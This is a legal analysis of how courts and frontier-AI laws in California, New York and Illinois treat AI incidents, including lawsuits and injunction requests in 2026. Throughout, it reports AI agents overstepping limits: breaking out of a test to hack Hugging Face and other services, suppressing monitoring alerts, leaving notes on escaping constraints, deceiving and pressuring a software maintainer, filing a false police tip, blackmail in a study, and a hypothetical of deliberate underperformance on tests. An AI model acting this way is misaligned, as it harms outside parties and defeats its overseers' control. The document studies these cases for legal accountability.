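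In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm had resulted. When it repeated the scenario, the model attacked just as often after researchers told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test, a fact that can decide a court case.

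In its own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

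| Incident | Who was affected | Known loss | Official or legal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face and four unnamed services | Cost of dealing with the break-ins, amount unclear | Preservation demand, 3 August; Alabama subpoena, 24 August; LASST suit, 29 September; California suit, 16 November |
| OpenAI agents, public by 28 September 2026 | RubyGems | Unclear | Florida cited it in a court motion, 28 September |
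| OpenAI agents, public by 28 September 2026 | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unclear | Florida cited it in the same motion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in a UK government test, disclosed 4 August 2026 | Outside accounts and services | Unclear | Casar asked OpenAI about it |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test, July 2026 | A software project and its maintainer | None, according to the institute | The institute published its investigation in October |
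| Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2026 | Philadelphia police | Time spent on a tip marked as spam | Police criticised the delay in October |

In October, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents about security incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But none of Anthropic's cases drew a response comparable to the one that followed the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Why the hacked company might lose

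If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of dealing with the attack, it would be a real plaintiff with a real expense, which Kyle Johnson could never be, but it could still lose.

Product liability would probably not cover the attack, because it applies to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes, and OpenAI was using these agents itself. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, but no sale of it led to the attack. Ramakrishnan lists a developer's own use of its AI as one of several gaps in product liability, along with the theft of a carelessly stored model.

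Courts could extend product liability to models that developers use internally by dropping the requirement of a commercial sale, but Ramakrishnan expects side effects. Product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective model might also become liable for injuries it caused. The gap in coverage matters because many people in the industry expect some of the worst accidents to come from models used internally.

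Hugging Face could instead claim *trespass to chattels*, the tort of interfering with someone else's movable property, such as a server. The leading California case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Over almost two years, Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails to thousands of the company's employees criticising how it treated its workers. Intel told him to stop and tried to block the messages, but he kept sending them.

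California's highest court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three because his emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor interfered with how they worked. Unwanted access alone was not enough to make him liable. Employees had lost time reading the messages, and Intel had spent money trying to block them, but the majority did not count either as harm to the computers.

Hugging Face would have better facts as a plaintiff than Intel did. The judges in *Hamidi* noted that Hamidi had not broken through any security barrier, and they accepted that a real threat to a system's functioning could support a claim. Hugging Face could distinguish its case from Intel's if the agents altered its data or forced it to shut down servers. If it spent money only on investigating the incident, *Hamidi* would be a serious obstacle. Trespass to chattels is also an intentional tort, and OpenAI would say that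 nobody there meant to touch Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face could probably prove the losses needed to sue under computer-crime statutes, but it would have trouble proving intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over the cost of responding to an intrusion if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. California's statute lets a system's owner recover what it reasonably spent checking whether an intruder had changed anything. But the federal act generally covers someone who *intentionally* gains access without permission, and California's covers someone who does so *knowingly*. An employee who starts a hacking exercise in what he believes is a sealed environment has neither intended nor knowingly caused an attack on another company. The agents may have behaved as if they intended one, but the law does not recognize intent in AI agents.

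The same problem would make a prosecution difficult, and by early December no charges appear to have followed Hugging Face's report to the FBI. The problem would also arise in Philadelphia, because Pennsylvania's offence of making a false report requires a person who knows the report is false.

LASST has tried to get around this problem with a California law that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the law bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and removing that defence does not obviously supply the proof.

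It could succeed by showing that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing and let them carry on. LASST alleges this, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bonta more cautiously alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If employees ignored the signs, they may have known enough for a computer-crime claim, but if they missed them, OpenAI was at most careless.

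LASST must also explain why it can sue, since the agents attacked Hugging Face's computers, not its own. Four other nonprofits faced a similar problem on 12 November, when they sued five AI companies for, among other things, interfering with the use of computer systems. They claimed the resources they had diverted from other work as their own loss (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California courts sometimes accept such a loss as enough to bring an unfair competition claim, but it does not prove that the companies did anything unlawful.

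### The case for negligence

Negligence requires neither a sale nor intent, so a developer that carelessly uses its own model can be liable even if no customer has ever used it. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model confirms a man's psychotic beliefs about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim, but he can sue for negligence. Likewise, if OpenAI's agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, her family could have sued for negligence whether or not the model was on sale.

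Hugging Face could reasonably argue that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI chose to test hacking ability with its usual filters off, it did not notice the escape, and there had allegedly been earlier warnings. But Hugging Face's loss may be purely economic, and California law limits claims for such losses. The state's highest court enforced that limit in 2019, in a case about natural gas that had leaked for months from an underground storage facility near Los Angeles and driven thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses sued over the customers they had lost, and the court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

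Ramakrishnan makes the same point with a hypothetical about a parrot. A famous stock trader carelessly lets his parrot escape, and it starts saying clever-sounding things about the markets. A stranger takes its advice and loses money. She cannot sue the trader, even if he should have foreseen her loss. Under current doctrine, the same rule protects the careless developer in his example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer.

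He proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. He applies this to a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, while the company spends heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Citing *Hamidi*, he says ordinary tort law gives the company no remedy. A court that wanted to help would have to take the definition of wrongful access from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make developers responsible for carelessly allowing it. The developer would then be liable for negligence alone, provided the agent's conduct matched the crime.

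He offers several reasons why judges could take this step without waiting for a legislature. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. They also made the agents, so they are more closely tied to the wrong than an employer is to a wrong by an employee. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had committed the fraud. The loss was purely economic, but the bank had reason to know the employee was a risk. A developer whose model has deceived people in tests similarly has reason to know of the risk.

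He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, that alone would let a jury consider whether the developer was negligent. The jury could still find that the developer had been careful. This would help a plaintiff such as Hugging Face, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its tests.

The proposal's weakness is that it could apply too broadly. After a widely reported attack, thousands of companies might check their own systems and bill the developer. A narrower duty could cover only those whose systems the agents had entered, which would include Hugging Face and the four other services but exclude anyone who had only bought extra security. Judges would also have to extend Ramakrishnan's wording because OpenAI never released these agents, though he treats losing control of a model much like releasing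 it. He admits that whether courts should recognise such duties at all is a difficult question.

Even this duty would do little for the targets of the Claude models. The software maintainer may have been angry or alarmed, but the institute found no harm to compensate. The Philadelphia police lost a little time on a tip that was marked as spam. It would also be unclear whether the maintainer should sue the institute that ran the test or the company that made the model.

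### Injury, trespass or publicity?

The Hugging Face intrusion led to a strong official response, although its victim had suffered no bodily harm and might not have a good damages claim. The fifteen attorneys general and Bonta could act without showing that anyone had been injured, so they and the FTC could have sent similar demands after Anthropic published its blackmail study in June 2025. Nothing comparable appears to have followed that study, and an injury requirement does not explain why.

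Unauthorised access better explains their interest in Hugging Face. It meant that OpenAI might have broken an existing law, and it cast doubt on the company's claims about the safety of its tests. The milder cases partly fit this pattern, since anyone can send a tip to the police or offer code to a public software project, and Claude's wrongdoing in those cases was mainly deception. But unauthorised access cannot be the whole explanation, because RubyGems and the Medicare portal seem to have mattered in American courts only as additions to cases about something larger.

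Publicity is harder to rule out. KQED noted that the attack was among the first publicly disclosed cases of advanced AI models hacking another company on their own. The victim announced it before OpenAI did, and California's law on advanced AI had not required OpenAI to report it. The Philadelphia tip also made the news but had little legal effect, so publicity was probably not enough without a serious incident. By the time of the tip, though, an AI agent doing something unauthorised was no longer new.

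OpenAI was also easier for states to pursue than Anthropic. Florida had sued it in June, before the attack, and several other states were already investigating it over harm to users. If Anthropic's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the letters might have come more slowly or from fewer states. Party politics explains less, since Bonta is a Democrat and the fifteen attorneys general who wrote in August are Republicans.

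Some evidence about events inside OpenAI became important only after the intrusion. The attorneys general cited reports that an agent had left notes telling other agents how to escape the company's constraints, and that earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems. Bonta cited OpenAI's finding that agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Officials can't be blamed for not acting sooner on the notes, which they learned about from news coverage of the attack, but the blackmail study had been public for more than a year.

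## Can a court halt AI development over harm that has not happened?

In the autumn of 2026, Florida and a group of nonprofits asked judges to stop AI companies from building more capable models. They could ask before any catastrophe because an injunction prevents harm rather than compensating for it afterwards, as damages do. But judges do not restrain a company solely out of fear of what it will do next, and most private plaintiffs still need some kind of injury before a court will hear their case.

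### Why an injunction needs different proof

In 1976 Los Angeles police allegedly choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop. He sued for damages and an injunction against most uses of the chokehold. The US Supreme Court held in 1983 that he could seek damages but had no standing to seek the injunction, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. If the Raines had sued OpenAI in federal court, their son's death could have supported a claim for damages, but to seek an order changing ChatGPT they would likewise have needed evidence of a continuing danger to themselves.

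A plaintiff with standing must then persuade the judge that an injunction is the right remedy. Before granting a temporary injunction, which lasts until trial, a federal judge asks whether the plaintiff will probably win and will probably suffer harm in the meantime that money could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales, partly because the lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

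State courts use similar tests. In a Vermont case, a man named Brunell asked for an emergency order against software updates that he said would destroy four autonomous AI entities. In an order published by the Vermont Judiciary, the court called an injunction an extraordinary remedy and quoted the state's rule that the "immediate and irreparable injury" must be to the applicant. Brunell had based his request mainly on the expected harm to the entities, not on his own loss of contact with them.

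### Standing to sue over the future

The leading federal case on future harm is *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that widened the government's power to intercept foreigners' communications. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government might well be watching, and some had started travelling to meet their contacts in person. An appeals court let them sue because it found their fear reasonable.

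The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, and said that a future injury must be "certainly impending". Justice Alito wrote that before any injury occurred, the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting communications, and capture the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. The plaintiffs' travel costs did not give them standing either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

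The "certainly impending" standard is less strict than it sounds. In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and it repeated that phrase as an alternative in 2014. It has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although the added lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about 1 in 200,000 per person. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could be expected to develop skin cancer as a result.

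Some AI executives give far higher figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. But an AI safety group could not use the environmental group's arithmetic. A small, independent risk of cancer for each of half a million people makes it very likely that somebody will fall ill, but a catastrophe that hits everyone or no one is no more likely to injure a large group than a small one. The chance of injury would therefore stay at about 25%, which would not satisfy a court that required near certainty.

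The closest precedent for a suit over the end of the world is a 2008 case in Hawaii. Two men sued to stop American support for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which they feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, holding that a speculative fear is not an injury and that an order against the US government would not stop a European project. The collider's physicists had published studies concluding that it was safe. Several AI developers, by contrast, have publicly described their own work as a possible threat to humanity, which gives today's plaintiffs evidence that the men in Hawaii did not have.

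Advocacy groups have also often claimed the money they spend fighting a practice as their injury. The Supreme Court largely rejected this argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, which they neither took nor prescribed. The associations had paid for their own studies of the drug and for campaigns against it, drawing resources away from their other work. The justices unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in this way.

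In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished a 1982 case in which a property company had given false information to the employees of a housing advice group. The company had interfered directly with the group's services, whereas the FDA had only done something the medical associations opposed. Under this rule, a nonprofit whose computers an AI agent had broken into could probably sue in federal court, but one that had merely published reports about such break-ins could not. Justice Kavanaugh accepted that nobody might have standing to challenge the FDA's decisions and suggested that the doctors take their objections to the government and the voters.

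### California's Unfair Competition Law

The four nonprofits sued in a California state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. They relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs base a claim on violations of other laws. A judge can also order a company to stop if it "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, which suits a case about models not yet built. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or the return of money the company took from them, but not damages.

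Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on the public's behalf. Some lawyers exploited it by accusing small businesses, such as car repair shops, of trivial violations and demanding settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. Plaintiffs who want to prevent a future catastrophe must therefore prove a past loss, though a small one will do.

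The loss can be staff time. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy that allegedly punished doctors for referring patients outside its network. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members. California's highest court held that such time can count if the organisation spends it responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had, and if it is separate from time spent on the lawsuit.

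The companies can use the wording of Proposition 64 against the nonprofits. Voters declared that they wanted to stop lawyers from suing without a client who had been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". The US Supreme Court tightened those requirements for organisations a year after *Aetna*, so the companies can argue that California's test should now be tighter too. The nonprofits have a good answer, because California's highest court decides what a California statute means. A trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* unless that court overrules it, but could decide that the facts of this case are different.

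### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from LASST, the nonprofit that had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they want the court to find unlawful:

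- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, or of superintelligence
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

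The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. California normally lets a private person sue directly over a public nuisance only if it has injured her in a special way, which may be why the nonprofits used the Unfair Competition Law instead.

California nonprofits are asking a court for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

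Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July intrusion and other real mishaps. Besides the cases in Australia and Philadelphia, it mentions an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. It then cites the companies' own warnings. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and according to a Google DeepMind paper, artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might "permanently destroy humanity".

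Some of the evidence comes from testing. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) describes allegations that agents manipulated the environments developers were using to evaluate them. He considers the Hugging Face intrusion the most important example in the 63-page complaint. That intrusion also began as a test, but the nonprofits can present it as something that happened to another company.

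The plaintiffs' own injury, the diverted resources that Swenson reported, is much more mundane than the one they want to prevent. Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, can at least point to other work they might have done. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, because it exists to deal with AI risk and would have spent its money on that anyway. The case can continue if just one of the four plaintiffs has standing.

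Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No company had filed an answer and no judge had ruled when Bot Mutiny wrote about the case a day later.

### Florida's motion

Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. According to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to stop developing a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" until it has "third-party approved safety guardrails". This request is narrower than the nonprofits' because OpenAI could resume development once an outside body had approved its safeguards.

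The state also wants to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. A judge could grant some of these requests and still refuse to interfere with new models. An order against a misleading safety claim, for example, would be ordinary.

Florida relies on the Hugging Face intrusion and several other incidents. Sutton (2026) notes in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that some of them happened without OpenAI's knowledge, which is relevant to whether the company can control its agents without outside supervision. The state also cites a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

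Florida's boldest argument is that OpenAI has already agreed with it. Company leaders had called for slower development, and Stan quotes Florida's claim that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, invited Sam Altman to join the state's request if he had meant what he said.

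After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes the company as wanting policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". A company can sincerely want limits on the whole industry and still object to one that applies only to itself. The pause could make an emergency order look unnecessary, but courts are wary of dismissing a case because a defendant has stopped voluntarily, since the defendant could then resume.

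The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October seek a similar order, which would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

Florida's consumer-protection statute authorises the attorney general to seek an injunction against anyone who has broken the law or is likely to, even if the state has lost nothing. When a government enforces such a statute, Florida's courts also tend to presume that the harm is irreparable. Judges have less reason to question whether a state has a stake in the dispute when it enforces its own laws, because it represents the public.

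| Who asks for the injunction | Where | Injury needed to bring the case |
|---|---|---|
| A private person or group | Federal court | A certainly impending injury, or a substantial risk of one |
| A private person or group using the Unfair Competition Law | California court | Money or property already lost because of the practice |
| California's attorney general using the same law | California court | None |
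| Florida's attorney general using the state's consumer-protection law | Florida court | None, if a violation has occurred or is likely |

The choice of court therefore matters. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court over the summer, arguing that it raised questions of federal law about children's data. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida asked for the case to be sent back because all its claims rested on state law. By September the state was filing in the Highlands County court where the case had started. Even in federal court, Florida might have had an easier time establishing standing than a nonprofit would. In 2007 the Supreme Court gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" when it sued over climate change, although later decisions have given that phrase less weight.

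### Could a judge actually order a halt?

Judges have stopped dangerous activities before anyone was hurt. In the 1970s a company with a state permit buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in the village of Wilsonville, Illinois. Experts testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because serious harm was highly probable. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published in September, answers "Not So Fast", and many lawyers are sceptical that a court would halt AI development.

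One of the judges, Howard Ryan, wrote separately that a court should require less certainty when the possible harm is more severe. His approach is the best legal basis for halting AI development. If the possible harm is the death of everyone, even a modest probability could justify an order, and damages would be useless afterwards. The nonprofits have some evidence that damages would be inadequate, because Anthropic warned in its share sale documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shavell's point about injurers who cannot pay supports injunctions as well as regulation, since judges grant injunctions when money would be an inadequate remedy.

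The companies' executives supplied much of the other evidence, and courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it. A company that has publicly warned of extinction will find it awkward to argue in court that the risk is speculative.

A developer could still argue that the harm is too speculative, despite its executives' warnings. Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go wrong with AI, from any developer, over an unspecified period, rather than the harm from Anthropic's next model. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime sounds at least partly like a joke. At Wilsonville, by contrast, the experts could examine the site and explain how the chemicals would escape.

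Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of danger increasingly persuasive but doubts that it justifies the orders the nonprofits want. He notes that developers can adequately control a system they don't fully understand, as happens with aircraft and medicines. He also treats the danger of AI as a separate question from whether the law lets a judge suspend a whole field of technology, so a court could believe every allegation about the agents and still conclude that only a legislature can order a freeze. California judges sometimes decline to decide unfair competition cases that would make them act as regulators, and banning more capable AI would put them in that role.

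If a new model is better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at hacking, a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable", and then make the same judgment about every later model from five companies. The appeals court in LabMD threw out the FTC's order because the order did not specify what the company had to do. Florida's request is easier to administer because an outside body would do the technical work, but the judge would still have to specify who could approve the safeguards and by what standard.

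The public interest is also contested. The Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation for fear of helping China, and an order from a San Francisco court would not bind Chinese developers. The companies can also argue that they are already acting, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that calls for outside safety checks. EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timetable or penalties.

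Voluntarily slowing AI development has its own legal risks. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users in Florida and California who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. A company would probably be safer from such a claim if it slowed down under a court order than if it did so by agreement with its rivals.

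The nonprofits have a reasonable chance of meeting the injury requirement but a poor chance of winning the freeze. Florida has a stronger case on injury, and a judge might grant it a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment of agents during tests. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody needs protection from a kind of accident that has already happened.

### What each kind of ruling would mean

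If the San Francisco court dismissed the nonprofits' case because they had lost no money or property, that would be good evidence for the legal explanation. The case would have failed only because the nonprofits themselves had not been harmed, despite real mishaps and years of warnings from the defendants. The dismissal would not mean that the practices were lawful or the dangers imaginary. Florida and California would also remain free to continue, so the dismissal would not show that the law always requires a victim, only that it requires a plaintiff who is entitled to sue.

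A defeat on the merits would count against the legal explanation. If a judge accepted that the nonprofits had standing but ruled that developing a dangerous model breaks no law, the main obstacle would be the lack of a law against developing one. Finding a victim would not make development illegal, although the victim could still sue for damages over what a model had done to her.

A victory would show that a court can act on a future danger, at least when plaintiffs can also cite past incidents. It would reveal less about staged demonstrations, because the judge could rely on the Hugging Face intrusion without deciding whether an experiment like the blackmail study would have been enough.

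## Do the laws written for frontier AI count laboratory findings?

Legislators don't need a plaintiff, so they could write a law that gives a disturbing test result legal consequences even if no one has been harmed. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on *frontier* AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. All four laws require developers to explain publicly or to officials how they deal with catastrophic risks, which can reveal laboratory findings. But the duty to report an incident usually depends on harm, and the three American laws don't count deception as an incident if a test was designed to provoke it.

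### California's four kinds of incident

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

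The law mainly concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or acting without meaningful oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Blackmail is a form of extortion, so the conduct in Anthropic's experiment is one of the kinds the law covers. But a threat to one executive would not normally risk deaths, injuries or damage on the scale the law requires.

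A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
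2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that counts under this law even if it causes no injury or damage. If a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the law would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

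The deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The blackmail experiment fails this condition because the researchers built the scenario to see whether models would misbehave. It would probably not qualify even without this condition, because the models acted against the staff of a fictional company, not against their developers, and blackmailing one person does not demonstrate a greater risk of mass death.

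The exclusion matters more for experiments in which a model tries to deceive its own developer, but it covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". Suppose a company tests a model's knowledge of chemistry, and the model deliberately gives wrong answers to appear harmless. The company designed that test to measure knowledge, so it might have to report the deception if the deception demonstrated enough additional risk. The same is true of deception during training or everyday work.

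### How the injury requirements got into SB 53

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, shows that a theft of model weights counted as an incident whether or not it hurt anyone. A loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception counted even without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk.

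By September the bill's supporters had given up much of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes made to answer opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies keep their assessments of internally used models out of public view. The exclusion for evaluations predates these changes, since it was already in the July version.

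California's injury requirement came from bargaining over the bill; neither tort law nor the rules of standing forced the state to include it. It had practical effects within a year. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was physically hurt, so OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion as a loss of control. Under the earlier wording, it might have had to, because Hugging Face spent money dealing with the break-in. OpenAI could still have disputed whether that was damage to a right in money or property.

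### Why exclude staged results?

Drafters have good reasons to keep test results out of an emergency reporting system. Companies run tests to find bad behaviour, so a company that tested thoroughly would have to file more reports than one that barely tested, which would discourage testing. An emergency office would also gain little from dozens of reports about repeated runs of one prompt. The 15-day deadline is better suited to events that need a quick response than to research results that may take months to interpret.

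Excluding laboratory findings has a drawback, because a test may give the earliest warning of a problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, and notes that this fits the safety literature in other fields. Airlines, for example, report near misses so that investigators can learn from them before a crash. A test in a simulated office is not quite a near miss, since no real person came close to harm. But SB 53 also leaves out most real near misses, which is harder to justify because requiring companies to report them would not penalise testing in the same way.

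The exclusion also gives developers an incentive to describe an embarrassing episode as part of an evaluation. The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and it usually has the best access to the evidence. Members of the public can submit reports, but they have to explain why the event qualifies, and the emergency office may choose not to review their reports.

### Where laboratory findings do matter in California

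SB 53 requires large developers to report test results outside the incident system. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

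A staged demonstration belongs in these summaries if the company treats it as part of a catastrophic risk assessment. For instance, blackmail in a test might be evidence that a model would resist human control. But the law does not specify which tests the company must run. The company writes its own *frontier AI framework*, which sets out how it assesses and manages such risks, and must follow the framework once it is published.

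The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. As under the consumer-protection statutes, the offence is the misleading statement rather than the model's behaviour. If a company told the public that its model could not escape oversight after its own tests had shown that it could, those tests could help prove a violation even if no one had been harmed.

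Employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks can report their concerns to the attorney general. The law protects them if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for an injury. Contractors lost this protection in the September amendments, so an outside tester who finds the same danger is less protected.

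A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the category. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called the amount excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Their objection is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a penalty this small gives a very large company little financial reason to disclose a damaging test result.

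### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

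The amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident in the same words, including the exclusion for evaluations. A staged result therefore does not trigger an incident report in New York either. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

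Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties start later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four kinds of incident and the exclusion, and sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois copied it almost exactly on this point.

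Illinois added the independent audits that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, so it could discover that a company had left an important test result out of its public summary. But the audit checks whether a company follows the rules, including its own, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

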